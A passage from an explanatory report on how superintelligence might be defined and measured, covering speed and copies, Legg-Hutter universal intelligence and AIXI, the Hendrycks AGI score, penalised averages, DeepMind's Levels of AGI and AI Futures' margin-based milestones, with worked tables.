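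Amodei's estimate of the speed is much lower than the speeds in Bostrom's examples. Computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons, as Bostrom points out, but a model needs an enormous number of operations to produce each sentence. Amodei based his estimate on the speed of AI systems in 2024, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but he thought better chips had roughly offset this.

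Amodei's definition requires ability above that of a Nobel laureate, in addition to speed and number. If we lower the ability requirement to the level of an ordinary expert, we can see how much speed and number achieve by themselves.

### What a year holds

A machine can get more done than a person by working without breaks as well as by thinking faster. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 2,000 of them, so even a machine that thinks at human speed could do about 4.4 years of full-time work in one calendar year.

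| Speed relative to a human | Thinking time in one calendar year | Equivalent in human working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10 years | 44 |
| 100 times | 100 years | 438 |
| 10,000 times | 10,000 years | 43,800 |

In one year, a system running nonstop at 10 times human speed would do slightly more than one human career's worth of thinking, counting a career as 40 years of 2,000 working hours each. At 100 times human speed, it would do about eleven careers' worth.

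The value of extra copies depends on the task. Suppose someone wants summaries of ten million court judgments, and each takes an hour to read and summarise. One employee would need 5,000 years. A million copies would finish in ten hours at human speed, or in six minutes at 100 times human speed.

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each of which takes a year of uninterrupted thought and depends on the answer to the one before. A million copies at human speed would still need 100 years, because all but one would have nothing to work on, while a single copy at 100 times human speed would need one year.

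Most large projects mix the two kinds of work. If a project would take one mind W years, and a fraction s of it must happen in order, then N copies running at k times human speed need

T = (W / k) × (s + (1 − s) / N) years,

ignoring the time they spend communicating. Take a project of 100 years in which a tenth of the work is sequential. A thousand copies at human speed would need about 10.1 years, and going from a thousand copies to a million would save only about a month more. One copy at 100 times human speed would need a year. A million copies at that speed would need about five weeks.

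Copies can also help with a sequential problem by trying different approaches to the same step. If each attempt has a 1-in-100,000 chance of finding the key idea, a million independent attempts are almost certain to find it. But identical copies may all have the same bad idea. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a fast mind should generally match a comparable collective. The only exception it gives is that people in a group often differ in knowledge and approach.

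Human science suggests that large collectives do not get results in proportion to their size. One reader commenting on *Superintelligence 5* claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists cannot keep up with most of what their colleagues publish. He had not published his figures, so they are weak evidence. A researcher who works on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first experiments in his field were simple and won a Nobel Prize, but each of his own had been much harder than the last. If the problem is organisation, better communication between AI copies might solve it, but it would not create more easy discoveries.

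### Why the digital advantages grow

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence:

- **Input and output speed:** Current language models can take in several books within seconds.
- **Internal processing speed:** More computing power can speed up a single line of reasoning or allow more of them at once.
- **Memory:** An AI system can keep far more in mind than a person, and current models have already memorised large parts of the internet.
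- **Substrate independence:** A system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- **Lossless replication:** Its operator can copy both the program and everything it has learned, and can pause, back up or restart a copy at will.
- **Sharing of experience:** Copies can pass on complete records of what they have seen and done. If they are similar enough, they can also share the raw adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings.

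A million copies of an AI would be very different from a million new employees because the copies wouldn't each need training and could share what they learn. A company has to train each new accountant, but it could train one AI accountant and copy it. If one copy learned something from a difficult audit, the others could learn it too. However, Genewein and colleagues caution that observing someone else's experience is not always enough to learn how to act.

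All six advantages increase with computing power. Humans also benefit from faster computers, but their brains stay the same, so the gap widens. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. Someone who can run one copy of an AI system today could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. Even if spending didn't grow, the computing cost of a fixed task would fall at least fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion now would cost less than $1,000 in ten years.

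These trends may not last, and more advanced models may use up much of the extra computing power. But if a definition requires a million copies, a system that falls short this year could qualify next year with the same software because its owner bought more chips.

Digital minds may have disadvantages too. Genewein and colleagues mention the researcher Neil Lawrence's argument that people develop deep models of the world because they communicate so slowly. They have to compress what they know into a few words and guess what others mean. A machine that can exchange vast amounts of data has less need for such models and may never form them.

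### A century of expert work in a year

A mind that can do a century of expert work in a year would be superhuman by almost any practical test. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years before he announced a proof in 1993. An equally good mathematician running at 100 times his speed would have needed 26 days, and could have produced about 14 results of that difficulty in a year, which no human mathematician has come close to doing. Someone who saw only the proofs would conclude that their author was far beyond any living person, even though Wiles could have found each proof himself.

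Rivals would be in the same position. A company that competes with such a system has to respond to each new product before the next one appears, and it doesn't help that its own engineers would have had the same idea 30 years later. The same is true of the guards in Vinge's thought experiment, whose prisoner thinks much faster than they do.

Speed and number are also easier to measure than quality. Researchers can measure whether a system does the same work as a human in a tenth of the time, but nobody knows how to tell whether a mind is ten times better in kind than a human one. Breadth would be a further advantage, since no human is an expert in everything. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that matched experts across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, though a weaker one than the form they adopt.

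The main objection is that this is ordinary intelligence with better equipment. Faster processing, larger memory and instant copying let a system do more of what people already do, but none of them is a new way of thinking. A calculator multiplies faster than any mathematician, but few people would say it has a superior mind. On this view, the word "superintelligence" suggests something incomprehensible, when the danger may instead be familiar mistakes made very quickly and on a huge scale. Bostrom himself has written that "qualitative" advantages, such as better learning algorithms, may be even more important than processing power and memory.

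One reply is that enough time changes which problems a mind can solve. Yampolskiy suggests looking for tasks that would take an average person longer to learn than 120 years, which he considers an optimistic lifespan. No human could master such a task, but a fast enough computer could do it in seconds. Similarly, a person who checked one possibility per second would need almost 32,000 years to check a trillion. A mind using the same method 10,000 times faster would finish in a little over three years.

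Taken to its limit, the reply could undermine the distinction between speed and quality. A person with unlimited time, paper and patience could carry out any computer program by hand. If a quality superintelligence is a program, the person could in principle produce all its answers, and the superintelligence would only be faster. But the person could do this without understanding any of the answers, like the man in Searle's Chinese room, so it seems more natural to credit the program with the insight.

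Extra speed also helps little on problems that grow exponentially. Each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations to check, so thinking 10,000 times faster allows only about 13 more choices in the same time. A million perfectly coordinated copies, each at 100 times human speed, could handle about 27 more. A better method can avoid checking most of the combinations. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that in AI research, brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. The reply shows that speed can bring some new problems within reach, but not that it can fully replace better thinking.

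### Waiting for the world

Thinking faster does not speed up everything a mind has to wait for. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, waiting a day for bacteria to grow would feel like 27 years, and a colleague's one-second pause would feel like nearly three hours. Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world, but it would still have to wait for results from the physical world.

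If a drug takes five years of thought and five years of experiments, a mind at 100 times human speed finishes the thinking in about 18 days but still needs five years for the experiments. The whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. More copies can run more experiments at once if there are enough laboratories, but they cannot start an experiment that depends on a result nobody has yet.

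Amodei's forecast accounts for this limit. The machines he describes work at up to 100 times human speed, but he predicts that they would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, about ten times the normal rate. He is "very skeptical" that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, even at that speed, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time.

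Amodei also argues that thought is a bigger bottleneck than it seems. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If that delay was mostly a failure to make a connection, a mind working at 100 times human speed might have needed three months. He thinks that many major discoveries in biology do not depend on each other, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Better experimental design could also reduce the number of experiments needed.

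The effect of faster thinking varies greatly by field. Mathematics needs hardly any experiments, but particle physicists already have more theories than they can test. Amodei doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. In chaotic systems, tiny errors grow so fast that even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.

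### The same test with and without a deadline

Whether speed counts towards superintelligence depends on whether the test has a time limit. Suppose the test is to prove a theorem that would take a leading mathematician seven years. A machine might need only four months of thinking at human speed but run at a hundredth of that speed, so it would take 33 years.

| Candidate | One month | Ten years | No limit |
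|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematician | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The same mind at 100 times the speed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A million copies at the original speed, if the steps must follow in order | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The slow genius | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| A dog's mind at a million times the speed | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the time limit is one month, the fast mind looks superhuman. If the limit is ten years, it gets the same mark as the mathematician, unless the examiners also count the other theorems it has proved by then. The slow genius passes only if there is no deadline, but it may be the only one ever to prove a theorem that is too hard for any human mind, however long that mind works.

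Definitions often contain a time condition that is easy to miss. Bostrom's quality form would exclude the slow genius, which thinks more slowly than a typical human, and Genewein and colleagues expect a superintelligence to be perhaps ten times faster than the groups of experts it outperforms. A deadline can also be too short for any mind. If the task is to show in a trial that a drug adds ten years to people's lives, every candidate will miss a five-year deadline unless the examiners accept indirect evidence.

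## How scores in different domains are combined

After testers set a deadline and measure a system in each domain, they need a rule for combining the results. The rule determines which domains count and whether great strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Much of the dispute over whether superintelligence means superiority in all areas or only in important ones is about how much weight each domain should get.

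### Two systems and four rules

Suppose testers score two systems in five domains, on a scale where human experts score 100 in each. One system, a specialist, scores far above 100 in three domains and well below it in two. The other, an all-rounder, scores slightly above 100 in all five.

| Domain | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 300 | 110 |
| Engineering | 280 | 110 |
| Strategy | 260 | 110 |
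| Everyday judgement | 60 | 110 |
| Comforting others | 40 | 110 |

The testers could require a score above 100 in every domain, count the share of domains above 100, or take either a plain average or one weighted by importance. Importance depends on who is judging. A general might give 30 per cent of the weight to each of the first three domains and 5 per cent to each of the others. The manager of a care home might give 40 per cent each to everyday judgement and comforting others, and split the remaining 20 per cent equally among the rest.

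| Rule | Specialist | All-rounder | Higher rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 in every domain | Fails | Passes | All-rounder |
| Share of domains above 100 | 60% | 100% | All-rounder |
| Plain average | 188 | 110 | Specialist |
| The general's weighted average | 257 | 110 | Specialist |
| The care home's weighted average | 96 | 110 | All-rounder |

The ranking reverses twice, although neither system has changed. If superintelligence required an average above 100, the specialist would qualify on the general's average but not on the care home's. If it instead depended on the share of domains in which a system scores above 100, the result would depend on the threshold chosen. Both systems score above 100 in "most" domains, but only the all-rounder does so in "virtually all" of them.

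If the list of domains leaves out everyday judgement and comforting others, the specialist passes even under the rule that a system must score above 100 in every domain. It also beats the all-rounder in every remaining domain. Supporters of the all-areas and strategic standards can therefore use the same rule and disagree only about whether those two domains should count. On the economic standard, comforting others counts to the extent that people pay for it.

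Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the rule for combining scores, not on the weights. In an average they can, so the specialist's plain average would still be 168 if its scores for everyday judgement and comforting others both fell to zero. Under the every-domain rule, no achievement in science can make up for a score of 60 in everyday judgement.

Averaging also treats points in different domains as comparable. If the testers adopted a new scale for science on which the specialist scored 150 instead of 300, its plain average would fall from 188 to 158, even though its ability in science had not changed. The result under the every-domain rule would stay the same, as long as 100 still meant expert level.

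### An average over every possible task

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter try to avoid relying on a list of human domains. They describe intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they include every environment that a computer could simulate.

An environment can be as simple as a guessing game. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will come up heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should discover this after a few rounds and change its guess.

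The Legg-Hutter score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- **Υ(π)**, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.
- **π** is the agent, which chooses each action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
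- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next number is 58. That answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test, so people score better by preferring the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions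 in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how difficult it is. A very complex environment is easy if it gives full reward whatever the agent does.

A simple example with three environments shows how the formula works. The first is a game from the paper that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The others are a small maze and chess. The program lengths and rewards are invented.

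| Environment | Program length K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Maze | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.001** | **0.119** |

The simple learner scores about 120 times as much as the perfect chess program. The real difference would be larger, because the rules of chess need far more than 10 bits. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue would score very low, below a basic program that records which actions brought rewards and usually repeats the best ones.

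### Why nobody can compute the score

No general method can calculate K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment. To show that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop. Finding a 50-bit description proves that K is at most 50, but it doesn't rule out a 40-bit one.

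Testers could still estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter compare this to testing whether a sequence is random. Statisticians check for many kinds of pattern, but a sequence that passes every check may still have a pattern they did not look for. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the score is not straightforward. These difficulties with one measure do not show that every test of intelligence must fail. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that it is not necessarily logically impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent.

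Nobody can compute the score, but mathematicians can describe the agent that would get the highest one, which Hutter calls AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its situation, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it updates these probabilities and chooses the action with the greatest expected reward across all possible futures. No computer could run AIXI exactly, since it relies on K, but researchers can build programs that approximate it.

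AIXI is the theoretical limit of intelligence on this measure, but it is not the best agent in every environment. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, explain that no other agent does better on the weighted average. A more specialised program, such as a large language model, may still beat it on a particular set of tests. If superintelligence required superiority in every computable environment, AIXI would not qualify.

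### Changing the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", a universal computer that can run any program, and choosing this machine is much like choosing a programming language. Suppose a different machine has the rules of chess built in, so that chess now takes 2 bits, the switching game 8 and the maze 9. The chess program in the toy case then scores 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.004, which reverses their ranking even though both programs play exactly as before.

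The choice of universal machine can greatly change an environment's weight in the Legg-Hutter score. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to each description. Mathematicians often treat this as harmless, since the added bits hardly matter when a description is a billion bits long. In the Legg-Hutter score, however, the number of bits is an exponent, so an extra 20 bits cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

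Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much the choice of universal machine can change an agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence score. In their example, an agent that starts with the action AIXI would take never gets any reward, while an agent that starts with any other action gets full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and many simpler agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also show that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can get almost the highest possible score on some machine. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

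They chose these machines to produce bad results, and they agree that the machines are unnatural. An ordinary programming language would not put nearly all the weight on a trap for AIXI. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. A definition could require that the machine be able to imitate a standard one with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard.

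The score therefore measures general intelligence only relative to a choice of machine, which determines the weights. It is much broader than a test of human school subjects, and with any reasonable machine, an agent needs to learn many different things to score well. But someone still has to decide how much each domain matters.

It is also unclear whether humans would do well on it. Legg and Hutter note that much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Yann LeCun, in which a device shuffles the million or so nerve fibres from a baby's eye in a fixed way. The signals carry the same information, but LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

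Yampolskiy claims that an agent combining all the AI abilities of 2020 would outperform any individual person, though perhaps not humanity as a whole, on average across all possible problems. He admits the claim is somewhat controversial and gives no calculation. If he is right, a system could qualify as superhuman by this average years before it was good at most of the things people care about.

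Genewein and colleagues suggest that if "all computable tasks" is too broad, the set could be limited to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would remove many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI. A softer version would keep every task but give more weight to the interesting ones, for example by choosing a reference machine on which they have short descriptions. Either version brings back Bostrom's "domains of interest" and the question of whose interests count. That seems acceptable, since a definition of superintelligence that nobody can connect to human concerns would be of little use to a forecaster or a legislator.

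### Ten abilities with equal weights

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a score that can be calculated by hand. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. The score covers ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from more than a century of human mental test data. Each ability contributes up to 10 points, and a system with all 100 counts as AGI.

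| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Stronger models have since replaced both of these, so the totals illustrate the method and are no guide to AI in late 2026.

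Aguilera Briones credits this approach with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a system cannot pass by excelling only at abilities chosen to suit it. But he distinguishes the psychologists' theory, which supplied the abilities, from later choices about AI, including the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability 10 per cent to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

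With equal weights, the score also depends on how abilities are divided. Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory makes up 30 per cent of the score and reasoning only 10. Merging the three memory abilities into one, and weighting the resulting eight abilities equally, would raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 65, but GPT-4's only from 27 to 29.

Common sense is one of five parts of general knowledge and is worth 2 points out of 100. Both models got full marks for it, on questions such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. ChatGPT still recommended walking to the car wash. Even if the testers had used the car wash question and taken away both points, the total would have fallen by only 2 points.

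The 10-point limit makes the score unsuitable for measuring superintelligence. A system gets the same 10 points for mathematics whether it matches a well-educated adult or surpasses every mathematician. If we cap every domain in the five-domain example at 100, the specialist's average falls from 188 to 80, while the all-rounder averages 100. Hendrycks and colleagues do not intend the score to identify superintelligence, which they define as Bostrom did in 2014. They also separately name systems that might matter strategically before AGI, such as "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research without human help. A government worried about either could act before any system reached a high total score.

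### Penalising weak spots

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 out of 100 on their scale and be unable to store any new long-term memories. They compare such a system to someone with amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects that a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for memory storage would get nine points towards AGI from its speed. He doubts that a system that retains nothing new between sessions can be called generally intelligent.

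Developers can partly hide the gap by letting a model process a large amount of text at once or by giving it a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think processing very long text is an inefficient substitute for memory and eventually fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the plain average with a family of averages that penalise weak abilities. For n scores, from s₁ to sₙ, the formula is

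Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1, the formula gives the plain average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches negative infinity, only the lowest score matters. (The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean replaces it there.) The two systems from the five-domain example show the effect.

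| Exponent p | Type of average | Specialist | All-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | 188 | 110 |
| 0 | Geometric | 139 | 110 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 95 | 110 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 40 | 110 |

The every-domain rule requires the lowest score to be above 100, so it lies at one end of this family. The plain average is much closer to the other end. Someone who finds the every-domain rule too strict and the plain average too lenient can choose a value of p in between.

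Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 instead of choosing one value. On this measure GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7. (Fourati gives GPT-5's plain average as 58 rather than 57.) GPT-5's geometric mean is only 16, mainly because it scored zero for long-term memory storage. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 per cent for storage. Its plain average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would be about 55.

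The paper points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 per cent. This is weak support, because the paper makes such comparisons for only two models and there is no obvious reason why a percentage on a set of puzzles should equal a percentage of general intelligence.

A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, however high the other scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, but the choice of number is arbitrary and heavily affects the result. A number a thousand times larger would still represent practically no ability, yet it would double GPT-5's geometric mean across ten abilities to about 31.

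Strict averages are also sensitive to how finely testers divide abilities, because a longer list of small abilities will usually contain more zeros. GPT-5 scored 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning despite scoring zero on one part, working out an unstated rule from feedback. When Fourati combines the parts with a weighted geometric mean, the score falls to 19 per cent.

Perhaps the clearest problem with the geometric mean is that it can give a very low score to a person of undoubted general intelligence. Suppose a blind mathematician scored zero for visual processing and full marks for the other nine abilities. Her geometric mean would be zero, or about 25 per cent if Fourati's tiny positive number replaced the zero, while her arithmetic mean would be 90 per cent. Penalising a weak spot heavily makes sense when the missing ability limits everything else, as memory may do, but the geometric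 mean penalises every weak spot this way.

### Better without a single scale

Some critics think that combining the scores at all is a mistake. In a 2017 essay for *Wired*, the writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which few people could do, but this does not make squirrels smarter than people. In a 2021 paper, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected the related assumption that progress on narrow tasks moves AI along a single path towards general intelligence.

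François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, argues that human intelligence is general only within the range of human experience. For example, people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple computer method. Chollet concludes that generality is a matter of degree and that one has to specify the range of tasks it covers. He still thinks people may build systems that generalise better than humans or over a wider range.

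People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise with one number, the *g* factor. This pattern can be used to argue for a single scale. But Chollet notes that the *g* factor describes differences between people on tests that people can do. AI systems need not follow the same pattern. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

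The best reply to Kelly is that one thing can be better than another without a single scale. If one flat is larger, cheaper, quieter and closer to work than another, a tenant who cares only about those four things can prefer it without deciding how much space to trade for quiet. Similarly, the all-rounder is better than human experts in all five domains, so it ranks above them whatever weights anyone chooses. Kelly's objection counts against definitions that average over domains, but it does not refute the all-areas standard, which needs no common scale across domains.

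The reply works only for a limited list of domains. Leike and Hutter prove that across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents sometimes behave differently, one can design an environment that leads both to a point where they choose different actions, then rewards one choice forever and the other never. The environment can be designed to favour either agent, however foolish. A machine could therefore never be better than humans at everything, and the all-areas standard has to exclude tasks designed only to make a particular agent lose.

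Without weights for each domain, a system that is better than human experts at science but worse at comforting people cannot be ranked above or below them overall. Someone first has to decide how much each domain matters. The same is true of any system that counts as superintelligent only because the definition requires it to be better in "virtually all" domains rather than all of them.

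## How far above human performance, and above which humans

Two people can agree on which domains count and still disagree about whether a system is superintelligent. One may require only that it beat the best living person in each domain, even if only narrowly. The other may require that it beat tens of thousands of experts working together, in a fraction of the time.

### Better than every individual

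"Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks it can do at that level. The paper's grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General system |
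|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | Calculator software | Online crowds of human workers |
| 1 | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2 | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3 | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4 | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Virtuoso AGI |
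| 5 | Better than 100 per cent of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | Artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles count only adults who have the relevant skill, so testers would compare a system's written English only with that of people fluent in it. This makes the same level much harder to reach in some fields than in others. For example, the median reader of Sanskrit has probably studied it for years, while the median driver is an ordinary adult.

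A system earns a level in the general column by reaching it on most tasks in a wide range of non-physical work, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues do not fix the share of tasks, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent, since people are generally intelligent without being consistent at everything. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two columns, arguing that generality is a matter of degree. They propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

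The top level requires no particular margin, so a system slightly better than the best human at nearly everything would be a superintelligence, and so would one a thousand times better. Percentiles cannot separate the two, because both systems would beat 100 per cent of humans. Winning a single match does not seem to be enough to reach the top level. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match but is placed at level 4, perhaps because he won one of the six games.

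*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper on game theory, requires even less superiority of its "superhuman" AI, which has to outperform a representative rational human in at least one game and never do worse than that human in any other. Human experts must also judge its strategy to be no worse than average in every game. A system that beat people at chess and drew with them at every other game could meet this definition.

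Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has compared superintelligence with people in particular jobs. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI superintelligence would "at some point on its development curve" make a better chief executive of a major company than any human, including himself (Angelo, 2026, in Fortune). Outlook Business adds that he expected it could outperform top scientists at research. The AI Corner's newsletter summary, *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*, describes his milestone as the point when systems run countries, companies and laboratories better than any human can.

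A whole job is a convenient test because it comes with its own mix of skills, so nobody has to list domains and weight them. But the results are hard to interpret, because a company cannot go through the same year twice under two chief executives, and its profits depend partly on luck. A test based on Altman's remark would also have to specify whether the human executive could use AI.

### A margin above the best

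The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has tried to put a number on "far better than the best human". In April 2025 two of its members, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, set out four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder:** does the coding in AI research as well as the company's best coder. With 5 per cent of its computing power, the company could run 30 copies for each of its human researchers, and each copy would finish tasks 30 times as fast as that coder.
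- **Superhuman AI researcher:** meets the same standard for all of AI research, including deciding which experiments to run.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** is vastly better than the best human researcher, with the same speed and number of copies.
- **Artificial superintelligence:** is vastly better than the best human professional at every cognitive task.

"Vastly better" means that the gap between the AI and the best human is twice the gap between the best human and the typical professional. The required lead depends on how the gap is measured. Suppose the median researcher does 1 unit of valuable work and the best does 8. By subtraction, the best is 7 units ahead of the median, so the AI must be 14 ahead of the best, at 22. Kokotajlo and Lifland count in doublings instead. The best researcher is three doublings above the median, so the AI must be six doublings above the best, at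 512. They also describe the gap as "2 doublings more", which could mean that the AI is only five doublings above the best, at 256.

The group's December 2025 revision avoids this problem by using standard deviations, a measure of how spread out people's abilities are. It also drops the thirtyfold speed and numbers from the early milestones, and adds an AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence now requires the double gap at "virtually all" tasks instead of every one. AI Futures (2025) states the rule as

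s(AI) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median)),

where s is the number of standard deviations above the median. Since the median person is at zero, the AI has to be three times as far above the median as the best human is.

Suppose abilities in a field follow a bell curve and the best human outperforms 99.9 per cent of the people in it. That person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and the AI must be 9.3 above it. Only about one person in 100 billion billion would be that good, and roughly a billion times fewer people than that have ever lived. AI Futures therefore asks readers to imagine drawing an unlimited number of people from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths.

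The threshold also rises with the size of the field. The best of a million people is about 4.8 standard deviations above the median, so the AI would need to be 14.3 standard deviations above it. The threshold would be much higher for teaching than for volcanology because more people teach. To limit such differences, the revision redefines the "median professional" as what the median would be if everyone who took the SAT, the American university admissions test, had trained for the job.

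Chess ratings show how much the choice of median can matter. The highest rating any human has reached is about 2,880. If the median professional is a grandmaster rated 2,500, the gap is 380, and adding twice that gap to the record puts the bar at 3,640. The best chess programs have ratings close to this, though they are rated on separate lists that don't exactly match the human scale. If the median is instead an ordinary adult with chess training, rated 1,800, the gap is 1,080 and the bar rises to 5,040.

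No chess program is close to a rating of 5,040, and perhaps none ever could be. A lead of 2,160 points implies that the best human would score about one point in 250,000 games, counting a draw as half a point. If a strong player could occasionally draw against perfect play, even a perfect program would fall short of that rating. A definition that requires a fixed multiple of human performance therefore needs an exemption, like Yudkowsky's "optimal", for domains with too little room above the best human.

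AI Futures would apply the rule to jobs. Under its definition, a superintelligence with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States at the required margin. This test is easier to check than "virtually all cognitive tasks", but it introduces the economic standard and leaves out any skill that no remote worker uses.

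Chalmers set a margin by comparing species. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The comparison conveys that the difference should be enormous, and it doesn't depend on how many people work in a profession. But it needs a scale that can measure both mice and people. Human tests in law, mathematics and most other subjects don't provide one, because a mouse would score zero on them, the same as an object with no intelligence.

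### Above a whole field of experts

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues (June 2026, since revised), requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts get ten years to work on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The superintelligence should also need less time than they do, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and it has to do this on virtually all tasks of human interest.

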